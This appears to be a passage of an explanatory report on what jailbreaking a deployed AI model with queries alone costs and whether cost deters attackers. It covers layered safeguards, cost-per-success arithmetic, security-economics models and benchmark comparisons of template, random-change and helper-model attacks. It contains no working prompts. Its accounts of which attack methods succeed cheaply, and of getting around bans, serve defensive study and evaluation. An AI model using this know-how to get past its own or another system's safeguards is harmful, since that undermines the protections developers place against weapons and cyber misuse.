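# What it costs to jailbreak a deployed AI model with queries alone, and whether higher costs deter attackers

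## What makes up the cost of a jailbreak?

Companies that sell access to AI models try to stop customers from using them for certain purposes, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of using a model, that makes it fulfil a request its developer's safeguards should block. Developers do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably beyond any provider currently, and that it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or "very expensive to produce". How well expense works as a defence depends on what an attacker has to spend, in money and other resources, and on whether that deters the attacker.

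### The safeguards on a deployed model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, distinguishes three jobs for safeguards: keeping users away from a system's harmful behaviour, keeping dangerous people off the system entirely, and keeping both protections effective as attackers learn. Most large developers now run several safeguards at once.

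The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Models trained this way still comply with some of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A filter is a separate classifier, usually a smaller AI system, that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses two filters. One checks every request, the other reads the request together with the reply, and either can block the exchange and log the incident. A jailbreak then has to get past the model and both filters in the same exchange. Filters sometimes block harmless content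 and sometimes miss harmful content, and a developer can choose which error to prefer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set that model's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

Account enforcement works more slowly. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account. A human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks like those that banks run on new customers make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. In the example, the developer also retrains the model and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so a working jailbreak may fail a day later.

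### What query access allows and withholds

Query access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its replies. Customers get it through a chat website or through an API, an interface that lets programs send queries and for which providers charge by the amount of text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that chat users can only exchange text with the model. They cannot remove the provider's standing instructions, change the format that wraps the conversation, or write the opening of the model's reply. API customers often control somewhat more of the input.

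Neither kind of customer sees the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or its internal scores. A researcher who has those can calculate which change to an input brings a forbidden answer closer. An attacker with query access has only the replies to go on, and a refusal carries little information, so the attacker buys progress with further queries. (With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the user can strip out the safeguards and needs no jailbreak.)

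### One bypassed request and a universal jailbreak

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they make a model do. A minor one gets answers only to requests that the filters block as a precaution, a narrow harmful one produces a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one produces a whole class of dangerous behaviours. A universal jailbreak generally means a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

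Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ on how many requests it must work on. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five domains, four covering weapons and one covering cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a procedure, automatic or trivially easy for a person, that turns any question into one the model answers as it would without safeguards. A method that fails on a fifth of requests would meet the first definition but not the second, so any price for a universal jailbreak has to be reported with the threshold used.

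Reusable jailbreaks matter most for the gravest harms, because building a weapon requires answers to many questions, and bypassing a single refusal yields only one answer. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies on the AI Security Institute's attacks on leading models, attributes much of the public confusion about jailbreaks to differences of this sort. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. A developer's report that the model is robust and a social media post showing it producing something toxic can therefore both be accurate.

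### Who counts as a low-resource attacker

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as a person with little or no experience in the harmful domain and less than $30,000 to spend, and they treat the term as equivalent to "lone wolf". They count an effort as a misuse attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

The definition leaves out many of the attackers governments worry about. Timm and colleagues cite cases of terrorist groups and states, as well as lone actors, using AI models. A state can pay a team of specialists for a year, and a well-funded group can hire experts in the harmful domain, so it needs less help from the model. Insiders at a developer may be able to access the weights or a version without safeguards, in which case the price of a query doesn't matter to them.

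At 2 cents a query, the $30,000 in the definition would buy 1.5 million queries, so a novice is more likely to run out of time, skill or nerve than money for the API. The inexperience in the definition concerns the harmful domain, so someone who knows no microbiology may still be very good at jailbreaking. Anthropic, in a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, likewise scores expertise in hacking separately from expertise in handling language models.

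### The items on the bill

| Item | When the attacker pays | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Once per jailbreak, and again after a patch | Stronger filters, secrecy about known methods |
| Queries | At every attempt | API prices, long inputs, a second model that helps write attempts |
| Accounts | At the start and after each ban | Identity checks, links between old and new accounts |
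| Hours | During the search and at every use | Refusals, suspensions, manual work |
| Skill | Mostly once, in learning or hiring | Methods that need practice with language models |
| Checking | At every answer | Ignorance of the subject, unreliable answers |
| Risk of a ban or a police report | At every attempt | Logging, data retention, human review |

Discovering a jailbreak is the largest one-off cost, but an attacker need not bear all of it. Anthropic's draft scale rates how easily someone can obtain a technique, from months of specialist work to finding it posted publicly, separately from how much effort the technique takes to use. Attackers can also buy a jailbreak instead of searching for one. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer itself buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price drops to what a novice might conceivably spend.

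Finding a jailbreak is a one-time cost, so the amount it adds to each answer depends on how many answers the attacker gets. A jailbreak that costs $1,000 to find adds $2 per answer if the attacker gets 500 answers, and $1,000 if they get only one. If the developer patches the jailbreak after ten answers, it adds $100 per answer.

The cost of accounts depends on how well a provider can tell that two accounts belong to the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a defence that tracks each user's behaviour over time, and acknowledges that the defence assumes a stable identifier such as an account. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the cost of a ban in hours. In their proposal, the red team, whom the developer pays to attack its system, keeps its accounts during the main test, but the developer adds time to a tester's score whenever that tester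 would have been banned. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

Published cost estimates omit checking the model's answers more often than any other item. A jailbroken model may give a wrong answer, sometimes because the jailbreak itself has made it less accurate, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. A novice will struggle to notice the error. Anthropic's scale rates a jailbreak lower if it takes an expert to tell the good outputs from the bad, because the attacker then has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. Red teams can check answers more easily because developers often give them an unreleased version of the model that answers everything, which they can compare with the jailbroken model. An attacker lacks this reference and may find the error only after weeks of failed work.

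The risk of being reported to the police is hard to price. In principle, it is the chance of being reported multiplied by the resulting loss, but that loss may be a prison term, which is not capped at the novice's $30,000.

### Cost per success

If each attempt has a recurring cost of *c* and succeeds with chance *p*, independently of the others, the average recurring cost per success is *c*/*p*. To derive this, let *E* be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with chance 1 − *p* it fails and the attacker is back at the start, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. For example, attempts that cost 2 cents each and succeed 5 per cent of the time take 20 tries on average, or 40 cents per success.

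Forty cents is the average cost, and an unlucky attacker pays more. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, or 64 per cent after 20 attempts in this example. To be 95 per cent sure of an answer, the attacker has to budget for 59 attempts, or $1.18.

Labour changes the cost far more than luck does. Suppose that half of the apparent successes are wrong and that a person paid $20 an hour takes ten minutes to check each one. Each apparent success then costs 40 cents in queries and $3.33 in checking, and the attacker needs two on average to get one correct answer. The total is $7.47, of which 80 cents is for queries.

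The formula breaks down when attempts are not independent or when *p* is not the same throughout. Some requests are much harder than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against several leading models of the time. On any one request the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Across the whole set, success rose much more slowly, because a small share of requests had success chances close to zero. (One small model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception: every request eventually worked.)

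If half the requests in a set succeed 9.9 per cent of the time and the other half 0.1 per cent, the average is still 5 per cent. An attacker who picks a new request at random for each attempt, and accepts whichever one works, still pays an average of 40 cents. An attacker who needs a particular answer has to make about 10 attempts or 1,000, depending on the request. The average across the set is 505 attempts, which cost $10.10. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these as separate cases for the same reason. The second case is closer to the position of someone working through the steps of making a weapon, who cannot skip the step that the model refuses to explain.

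Earlier attempts also affect later ones. An attacker who learns from failures raises *p*, but the provider can lower it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If the provider bans the attacker, they need a new account to continue. The twentieth attempt may therefore cost more than the first and be less likely to work.

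### Why published figures run from cents to thousands of dollars

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why an attack success rate from a paper usually can't be used as *p*. Most such rates give the share of harmful requests on which an attack eventually worked, whatever the number of tries. In one comparison they re-examine, a method scored 89 per cent and its rival 31 per cent, but the first had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had one. With 392 tries, a 1 per cent chance per try becomes a 98 per cent success rate. At 2 cents a try, dividing by 0.98 gives a cost per success of about 2 cents, when the true figure is $2. *TRACE* (2026) avoids the error by dividing the average spent on each request, over all tries, by the success rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) observes that the standard rate alone does not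 measure effort, since a success on the first query counts the same as one that uses the whole query budget.

The definition of success can change the result even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) judged the output of eight attacks on three small open-weight models in several ways. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 4 of 150 when another model graded the replies for specific and convincing content. The attacker did and spent the same in both cases, so the cost per success differed 36-fold. In one batch of 50 replies, 31 merely restated the request.

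The published prices also cover different things. The "less than 2 cents per jailbreak" in *The Trojan Example* (2025) covers the API charges for one attempt with an existing method. Timm and colleagues report the cost of searching for a universal jailbreak for someone who already has their toolkit, which was about $58 for one model and $278 for another. They give only lower bounds for two models on which they found none. Their costs differ more than a hundredfold between models, so the highest are in the thousands of dollars. Other studies measure computation or time instead of money. Boreiko and colleagues count the arithmetic operations needed to produce an attack, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the computation at each step, including that of any helper model. Davies counts his team's working time, which was about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another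 released six months later. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, those seven hours come to $700, excluding query charges.

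## When does security economics say an attack is worth making?

Since the 1960s, economists have modelled decisions like whether to pay for a jailbreak, first for crime in general and later for attacks on computers. In these models, offenders weigh what they would gain from an offence against everything they would spend or lose, including through punishment.

### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Utility here means how much an outcome is worth to the person concerned. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

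*EU* = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

where *p* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is the offender's income from the offence and *f* is the punishment converted into money. For a prison term, *f* is the lost earnings plus whatever the person would pay to keep their freedom. *Y* covers "monetary plus psychic" income, which leaves room for motives such as revenge or excitement.

Someone who cares only about the average outcome in dollars gains from the offence if *Y* − *pf* exceeds the return from their best alternative. A jailbreaker's alternatives may include a textbook, a search engine or an open-weight model. If one of those gives nearly the same answer, the jailbreak is worth only the small difference.

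Raising *p* or *f* makes an offence less attractive, but equal percentage increases may not deter equally. If an offence carries a 10 per cent chance of a $5,000 loss, the expected penalty is $500, and doubling either the chance or the loss raises it to $1,000. Both changes deter a person indifferent to risk equally, but the doubled loss deters a person who dislikes risk more, and the doubled chance deters a person who enjoys risk more. Judges have long held that certainty deters better than severity, and Becker cites two studies of American data on seven felonies that usually found the same. He infers that offenders, on balance, like risk. A simpler explanation would also fit, which is that someone who hardly thinks about the distant future sees little difference between a ten-year sentence and a twenty-year one.

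Becker also asked how much a society should spend on enforcement. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few severely, because police and courts cost money. A company that sells access to a model is in nearly the opposite position. Its software can check every query, so a high chance of detection costs little per query, though false alarms annoy customers. But the harshest penalty it can impose on its own is closing the account, which costs the attacker roughly the price of a new one. Unless it reports users to the police, it therefore has to rely on a high chance of detection rather than severe punishment.

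### Why most feasible attacks never happen

Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that for attackers who want money, the average gain from an attack must exceed its cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash. Security engineers have traditionally asked instead whether a sufficiently motivated attacker could get in, but Herley objects that this cannot describe the internet as a whole. Two billion people use the internet, and even if two million of them were criminals, there would be a thousand users for every attacker, so most users can't have a persistent attacker of their own.

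The last of these costs often limits the business. A thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", a person who accepts a transfer that the bank could reverse and sends the money on in a form that it can't. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers before the bank notices, so the supply of mules matters more than the supply of passwords. Similarly, a fraudster might jailbreak a model to write more convincing emails more cheaply, but if they were already short of mules, the extra victims may bring in little money.

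Choosing victims also adds to an attacker's costs. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and an attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. Herley calculates that the attacker must find a visible trait 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

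In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley explain that people who use their dog's name as a bank password escape theft because too few others do the same. Suppose that 1 per cent of people do it, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. A thief who tries a million people then gets into one account. If a hundred thieves try this, they all end up in that account and have to divide the money. *Small World*, a paper on such collisions, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone.

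Users of a deployed model don't protect each other like this, because they all query the same model. A weakness that one person finds through one account will usually work through every other account, which makes a jailbreak more like a flaw in widely used software than like a bad password.

### Cheap attacks that scale, and costly ones that do not

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divides attacks by how their costs grow. If *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* users, a scalable attack has *C*(2*N*) < 2*C*(*N*), usually by a wide margin, because a program carries it out. A non-scalable attack takes some effort for each victim, so *C*(2*N*) = 2*C*(*N*). In both cases, attacking twice as many users doubles the reward.

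One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each target, valued at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same money. To match the spammer's income, this attacker must succeed far more often or take far more from each victim. In one experiment, personalising emails raised the success rate from 16 to 72 per cent, or 4.5 times, but the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people. The spammer can't afford to personalise emails by hand, because each one earns less than a thousandth of a cent on average.

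Mass attacks also reduce what the careful attacker can earn, because they flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers and push prices down. The spammer can respond by sending more, but the careful attacker's cost per victim stays the same. The careful attacker can therefore profit only from unusually valuable victims who can be recognised in advance. Such people are rare. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very large fortunes pull the average up. Everyone else gets a lot of spam but almost no skilled, personal attacks.

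Language models could change this division. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that a model can do the reading and tailoring that used to take a person, so an attack can be both personal and scalable. Errors matter little to such an attacker, because if 10 per cent of attempts fail when the model invents something, the attacker loses only about 10 per cent of the proceeds. If the paper is right, a jailbreak for fraud is worth more than the economics of spam suggest, since each use may earn more than a mass email and still need no human labour.

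### The attacker who avoids work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from evidence that attackers on the web were using only about 100 of some 50,000 known software vulnerabilities, although security advice commonly assumes that attackers will eventually exploit every weakness they can. They argue this is because an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, costs a lot to develop and very little to maintain, so an attacker who has one that works keeps using it and builds or buys another only when the old one is no longer profitable. Most mass attackers also take exploits from a shared pool instead of writing their own.

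In their model, the best time to switch to a new exploit is

*T*\* = (1/*δ*) · ln[*C*/*r* − *G* · *δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)]

Here *C* is the cost of developing the new exploit and *r* is the revenue from each compromised machine, so *C*/*r* is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to recover the cost. *G* is the number of machines that the new exploit would reach but the old one doesn't. Owners patch their machines at rate *λ*, and the attacker discounts future income at rate *δ*. The attacker waits longer to switch if the new exploit is more expensive, and switches sooner if it reaches more new machines. If two vulnerabilities affect the same version of the same program, *G* is zero and the attacker has little reason to develop an exploit for the second.

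Allodi and colleagues tested this on attack records from more than a million computers whose owners shared data with the security company Symantec. They could not observe when attackers adopted an exploit, so they used the time between successive attacks on similar machines instead. For about 800 days after an attack, the next attack was more likely to use the same vulnerability than a new one. In an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) likewise put the life of an exploit at two years. The predictions held less clearly for server software, and the data end in 2013.

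A work-averse jailbreaker would behave in much the same way, taking a known jailbreak from a forum and using it until it fails. But there are two reasons to expect jailbreaks to be replaced faster than software exploits. First, owners of ordinary software may take more than six months to patch 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, so an old exploit loses its value slowly. The provider of a hosted model can patch it for every user at once. Second, work aversion depends on a high development cost. As *C* approaches zero, the economic model becomes the traditional one, in which the attacker exploits everything. Timm and colleagues estimate that a new jailbreak costs $58 for the cheaper of two models, which is close to that case, at least for someone who already has the necessary tools.

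### The break-even condition for a jailbreak

Carlini and colleagues value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and developing the exploit. The same accounting works for a jailbreak once it includes running costs and punishment. An attack is worth making if

*N* · *v* > *F* + *N* · *m* + *P*

where *N* is the number of uses, *v* the value of each use over the best alternative, *F* the discovery cost, *m* the cost per use and *P* the expected penalty over all the uses. Dividing by *N* gives the least that a single use must be worth:

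*v* > *m* + (*F* + *P*)/*N*

Suppose the search costs *F* = $300, close to the $278 that Timm and colleagues estimate for one model, and each use costs 40 cents. With no penalty, an attacker who wants one answer must value it at more than $300.40. An attacker who wants 1,000 answers must value each at more than 70 cents, because the search adds only 30 cents per answer.

Suppose somebody else finds the jailbreak and publishes it. A jailbreak is usually text or a short description of a method, and copying it costs nothing, so *F* falls to zero for every reader. The threshold becomes 40 cents for both attackers, which is a modest saving for the one with 1,000 uses but a drop by a factor of about 750 for the one who wants a single answer. Publication therefore matters most to people who would never have paid for a search, and they presumably far outnumber those who would.

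Unlike a discovery cost, the expected penalty grows with the number of uses. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a prosecution that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid, the expected penalty for one use is $10. Over 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one prosecution is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5 per cent, so the expected penalty is about $9,517, or $9.52 per use.

| Least value per use at which the attack pays | 1 use | 1,000 uses |
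|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds the jailbreak, no penalty | $300.40 | $0.70 |
| Someone else publishes it, no penalty | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Attacker finds the jailbreak, with penalty | $310.40 | $10.22 |
| Someone else publishes it, with penalty | $10.40 | $9.92 |

The discovery cost shrinks to almost nothing when spread over many uses, but the penalty hardly shrinks and still applies after the jailbreak is public. Herley points out that any cost that grows in proportion to the number of victims stops a mass attack from scaling, which is why people have proposed a small charge on each email to stop spam. Increasing *F* tenfold, from $300 to $3,000, raises the threshold for 1,000 uses from 70 cents to $3.40 if there is no penalty, but has no effect once the jailbreak is public. Adding $3 to the cost of each use has about the same effect on an attacker who uses the jailbreak 1,000 times, and it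 works even after the jailbreak is public.

Under this condition, whoever paid for a jailbreak also has a reason to keep it secret. Publishing it brings in competitors, who reduce *v* for anyone selling the results, and alerts the provider, whose patch ends the uses early. The discoverer can instead sell the jailbreak, and a hundred customers paying $3 each would cover the $300 cost. But every customer can then copy or resell it. Herley quotes the information economists Shapiro and Varian as saying that when many people sell the same information, competition "pushes prices to zero".

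Like the cost per success, *F* is an average, and an attacker has to pay for a search before knowing whether it will succeed. Someone who can afford only $300 may spend it all on a search that fails.

### Where the condition fails

Multiplying *N* by *v* assumes that each use has a value of its own. That suits fraud, where a bad email loses the sender one victim. But someone building a weapon may need thirty correct answers and get no value from twenty-nine. If each answer has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all thirty are right only 4 per cent of the time. The expected payoff is then the value of the whole project multiplied by its chance of success, so an error rate that matters little in fraud may ruin the project.

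People who attack for reasons other than money are harder to account for. Carlini and colleagues leave them out, though they mention the Morris worm, an early internet attack driven mainly by curiosity, and the ideological defacement of the US Department of Justice's website in 1996. Becker's psychic income covers such motives in principle, and Allodi and colleagues allow revenue to take the form of "kudos" on hacker forums, but these rewards are hard to measure. If an analyst can work out how much someone values status only by watching what that person does, the condition can't predict behaviour because it is consistent with anything the person might do.

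For a jailbreaker who enjoys the search, the hours in *F* are part of the reward, and a model with a reputation for being unbreakable may be the most attractive target. Raising *F* could therefore draw in more of these people instead of deterring them. Many of them have no harmful use in mind, but they gain status by showing others what they found. If they publish a working method, everyone who does intend harm can use it without doing the search themselves.

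Forum discussions suggest that many people are curious about jailbroken models but few are willing to pay for them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found many requests for free access to such tools, and excited posts by people who had got a jailbroken model to talk about crime, mostly in very general terms. It concludes that safeguards do make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime at scale. The condition predicts this for people with a low *v*, because even a small cost deters them. Forum posts are weaker evidence about people with a high *v*, who have good reason not to post.

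Attackers also act on the odds they believe they face. Becker says that his approach does not require perfect knowledge or fast calculation, but a penalty deters people only to the extent that they expect it. Someone who treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of prosecution as zero will act on the no-penalty figures in the table. Attackers can also misjudge the gain. A novice who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one will overvalue a jailbreak and may go ahead with a project that was never going to work. The people who most overestimate their chances are the most likely to try, so the attacks that happen will include many that a well-informed person would have rejected.

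The condition gives no protection at all when the attacker places an enormous value on success. Herley notes that an infinite gain would remove the constraint, and sets the case aside because no theft yields infinite money. A person who wants to kill thousands of people may put no price on doing so, and may expect to die in the attempt, in which case a prison sentence adds little to *P*. Such a person is limited only by what they have. With a budget *B*, the condition becomes

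*F* + *N* · *m* ≤ *B*

A novice with $30,000 who needs 1,000 answers at 40 cents each can afford a discovery cost, *F*, of up to $29,600. Raising *F* from $300 to $3,000 would discourage many curious or greedy people but would not stop this novice. Raising it to $40,000 would stop the novice, unless they found a partner or a cheaper method. If someone else published the jailbreak, the novice's total cost would drop to $400.

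## What does one usable answer cost?

The break-even condition takes the cost of each use, *m*, as given. For an attacker who already has a method and wants an answer to one harmful request, *m* depends on how many queries the method needs, the price of a query, and how often the answers are right, because the attacker pays for the wrong ones too.

### How many queries a success takes

An attack success rate means little without the query budget behind it, so *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 11 published attacks with the same budget of 100 queries per harmful request. Three of the attacks use fixed sets of human-written templates, one makes random changes to the request and tries again, and seven use a helper model to write the attempts. Each attack tried to get GPT-4o and four open-weight models to answer 200 harmful requests. For each request, the attack stopped at its first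 success or when it ran out of queries, and refusals counted towards the budget.

The ranking of the attacks depended on the number of queries allowed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest target, one of the helper-model attacks succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests within five queries, compared with 43.5 per cent for random changes. By 100 queries, random changes had succeeded on 96 per cent of requests, compared with 91.5 per cent for the helper-model attack.

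The study also recorded the average number of queries each attack used per request, including requests where it failed. Dividing that number by the attack's success rate gives the average number of queries per success.

| Attack (average over five models) | Success rate | Queries per request | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful helper-model attack | 98.7% | 3.9 | 4 |
| Best set of eight templates | 90.7% | 8 at most | 9 at most |
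| Random changes | 81.3% | 42.5 | 52 |
| Second most successful helper-model attack | 70.3% | 40.3 | 57 |
| Least successful helper-model attack | 27.7% | 80.4 | 290 |

Random changes had a higher success rate than six of the seven helper-model attacks, took fewer queries per success, and needed no second model. The best templates did better still. The top helper-model attack took only four queries per success, but its helper often rewrites a request several times before sending anything to the target, and the table leaves out those rewrites. None of the seven helper-model attacks used both the fewest queries and the fewest helper calls.

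Simple methods did much worse against newer commercial models. In a second test, with 20 queries per request and a stricter definition of success, the same eight templates worked on 86 and 76 per cent of requests to two open-weight models, but on only 33 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Random changes worked on 12 per cent or less for all three commercial models. The test also included two of the older helper-model attacks, and the better one for each model worked on 50 per cent of requests to GPT-5, 54 per cent to Gemini and 43 per cent to Claude. The better attack varied by model, so an attacker who didn't know in advance which suited the target might have had to pay for both.

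### Why the last requests cost the most

Because some requests are much harder than others, larger budgets bring smaller and smaller gains. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* derives a formula for this. It assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. For large *N*, the share of requests that succeed within *N* attempts is then approximately

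1 − *A* · *N*^(−*α*)

where *A* is a constant that depends on *α* and *β*. The share still failing shrinks as a power of *N*. If *α* is small, many requests are close to impossible and extra attempts achieve little.

The paper tested the formula on 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes succeeded on 83.3 per cent of requests within 200 attempts and on 92.6 per cent within 1,000. A second method's success rate rose from 66.9 to 75.2 per cent over the same range. If the formula holds, halving the number of requests that still fail takes about four times as many attempts with random changes and about 48 times as many with the second method.

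By the same figures, an attacker who tries random changes on 100 requests, with up to 200 attempts each, succeeds on about 83. That averages at most about 240 attempts per success, even if every request uses all 200. Raising the limit to 1,000 adds about nine successes, but the roughly seven requests that still fail use some 5,900 further attempts alone. Each extra success therefore takes at least 630 more attempts.

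### Queries, computation and dollars

Researchers count queries because they can do so for any model, even one whose workings are secret. Queries also matter to attackers because providers limit how fast customers can send them, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. If each query carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a ban, an attacker who needed 52 queries would have a 41 per cent chance of being banned, compared with 4 per cent for one who needed four. But a ten-word question and a ten-page one each count as one query. The count also leaves out API prices and the work of writing templates by hand, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

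*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a paper from October 2026, builds the risk of detection into the success rate by taking something off for each extra query. Each request receives the score

max{0, *S* − *c*(*K*/*N*)²}

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *K* is the number of queries after the first, *N* is the most that the attack may use, and *c* sets the size of the discount. The paper sets *c* at 0.2, so a success never scores below 0.8, however many queries it took.

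That discount is too mild to stand in for cost. In tests on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, a helper-model attack succeeded on 31 per cent of 100 requests and a single-query attack succeeded on 25 per cent. After the discount, they scored 24.8 and 25. But the first attack used its full 20 queries on every request, or about 65 queries per success, while the second used four per success. The discount also depends on each attack's own query limit, so a success on the last of 20 queries loses as much as a success on the last of 250. The score does penalise repeated queries, but an attacker deciding what to spend would learn more from the number of queries per success.

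*Risk Under Pressure* measures an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, including those of the model that judges the replies. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Counting operations makes it possible to compare an attack that takes a few heavy steps with one that takes many light ones, and the count doesn't depend on hardware or prices. The study ran three kinds of attack on ten open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters, allowing up to ten steps per request, and measured the average computation used by the time half the requests had succeeded.

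For an attack that needs the model's weights, the cost of one usable answer rose 20-fold between the smallest and largest versions of one model, Qwen2.5. Much of that rise reflects model size, because the larger version has about 15 times as many parameters and so needs about 15 times as much computation for the same step. For a template attack, the cost rose only 2.8-fold, and the success rate barely fell, from 99 to 94 per cent. Someone with only query access couldn't run the first attack on the target. They could develop it on a small open-weight model and then try the result on other models, but when the researchers did this, success levelled off at 15 per cent. The template result is therefore more relevant to query access, and it suggests that size alone protected these models very little.

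The computation needed also varied by subject. In a version of Qwen3 4B with additional safety training, requests about harassment took about five times as much computation as requests about cybercrime. The additional training raised the overall computation needed for the template attack by about 16 per cent, but it also made cybercrime requests yield more successes per unit of computation. The average over all subjects can therefore rise while a particular attacker needs less computation to get the answers they want.

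Computation is a poor guide to what the attacker pays. The provider runs the target model and sets its own price, and outsiders can only guess how much computation a commercial model uses. Measuring computation also leaves out human effort. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero computation, though they add that such jailbreaks are likely to stop working on newer models. The computation also costs little. In *Risk Under Pressure*, a run of 200 requests took up to an hour on one graphics card for the attacks that need only query access, and three to ten hours for the attack that needs the model's weights. If the card rents for $1 an hour, that is at most half a cent per request for the query-only attacks and five cents for the attack that needs weights.

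A dollar figure combines the number of queries, their length and the provider's prices, and budgets are usually in dollars too. Timm and colleagues price reusable jailbreaks in dollars. *TRACE* divides the cost per success with a defence by the cost per success without it, and this ratio can be calculated in dollars or any other unit. *The Trojan Example* estimated in 2025 that an attempt cost less than two cents, but newer models have since replaced the ones it covered. Dollar figures go out of date quickly because prices change, and they usually leave out unpaid hours and lost accounts.

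The price can vary widely with the choice of method. In He and colleagues' test against GPT-4o, random changes took about 118 queries per success, and the most successful helper-model attack took about four. Assuming a third of a cent per query, a success costs roughly 39 cents with random changes and a little over one cent with the helper-model attack, plus whatever the helper model costs. Either sum is trivial for an attacker with $30,000, or even $30.

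### How often a jailbroken model is right

Most of these studies count a jailbreak as successful if another model classifies the reply as harmful. That doesn't show whether the instructions would work, which is hard to study because grading a weapon recipe takes an expert and testing it would be dangerous. Measuring how much the jailbreak worsened the answer also requires an unrestricted version of the same model for comparison.

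Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making harmless questions forbidden. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions in mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and marked the answers against the known solutions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they couldn't retrain, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, so that the model's own safeguards would refuse them. They define the jailbreak tax as

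(*B* − *J*) / *B*

where *B* is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse, and *J* is its accuracy when jailbroken, counting only the questions it answered. A tax of zero means that the jailbroken model is as good as the original.

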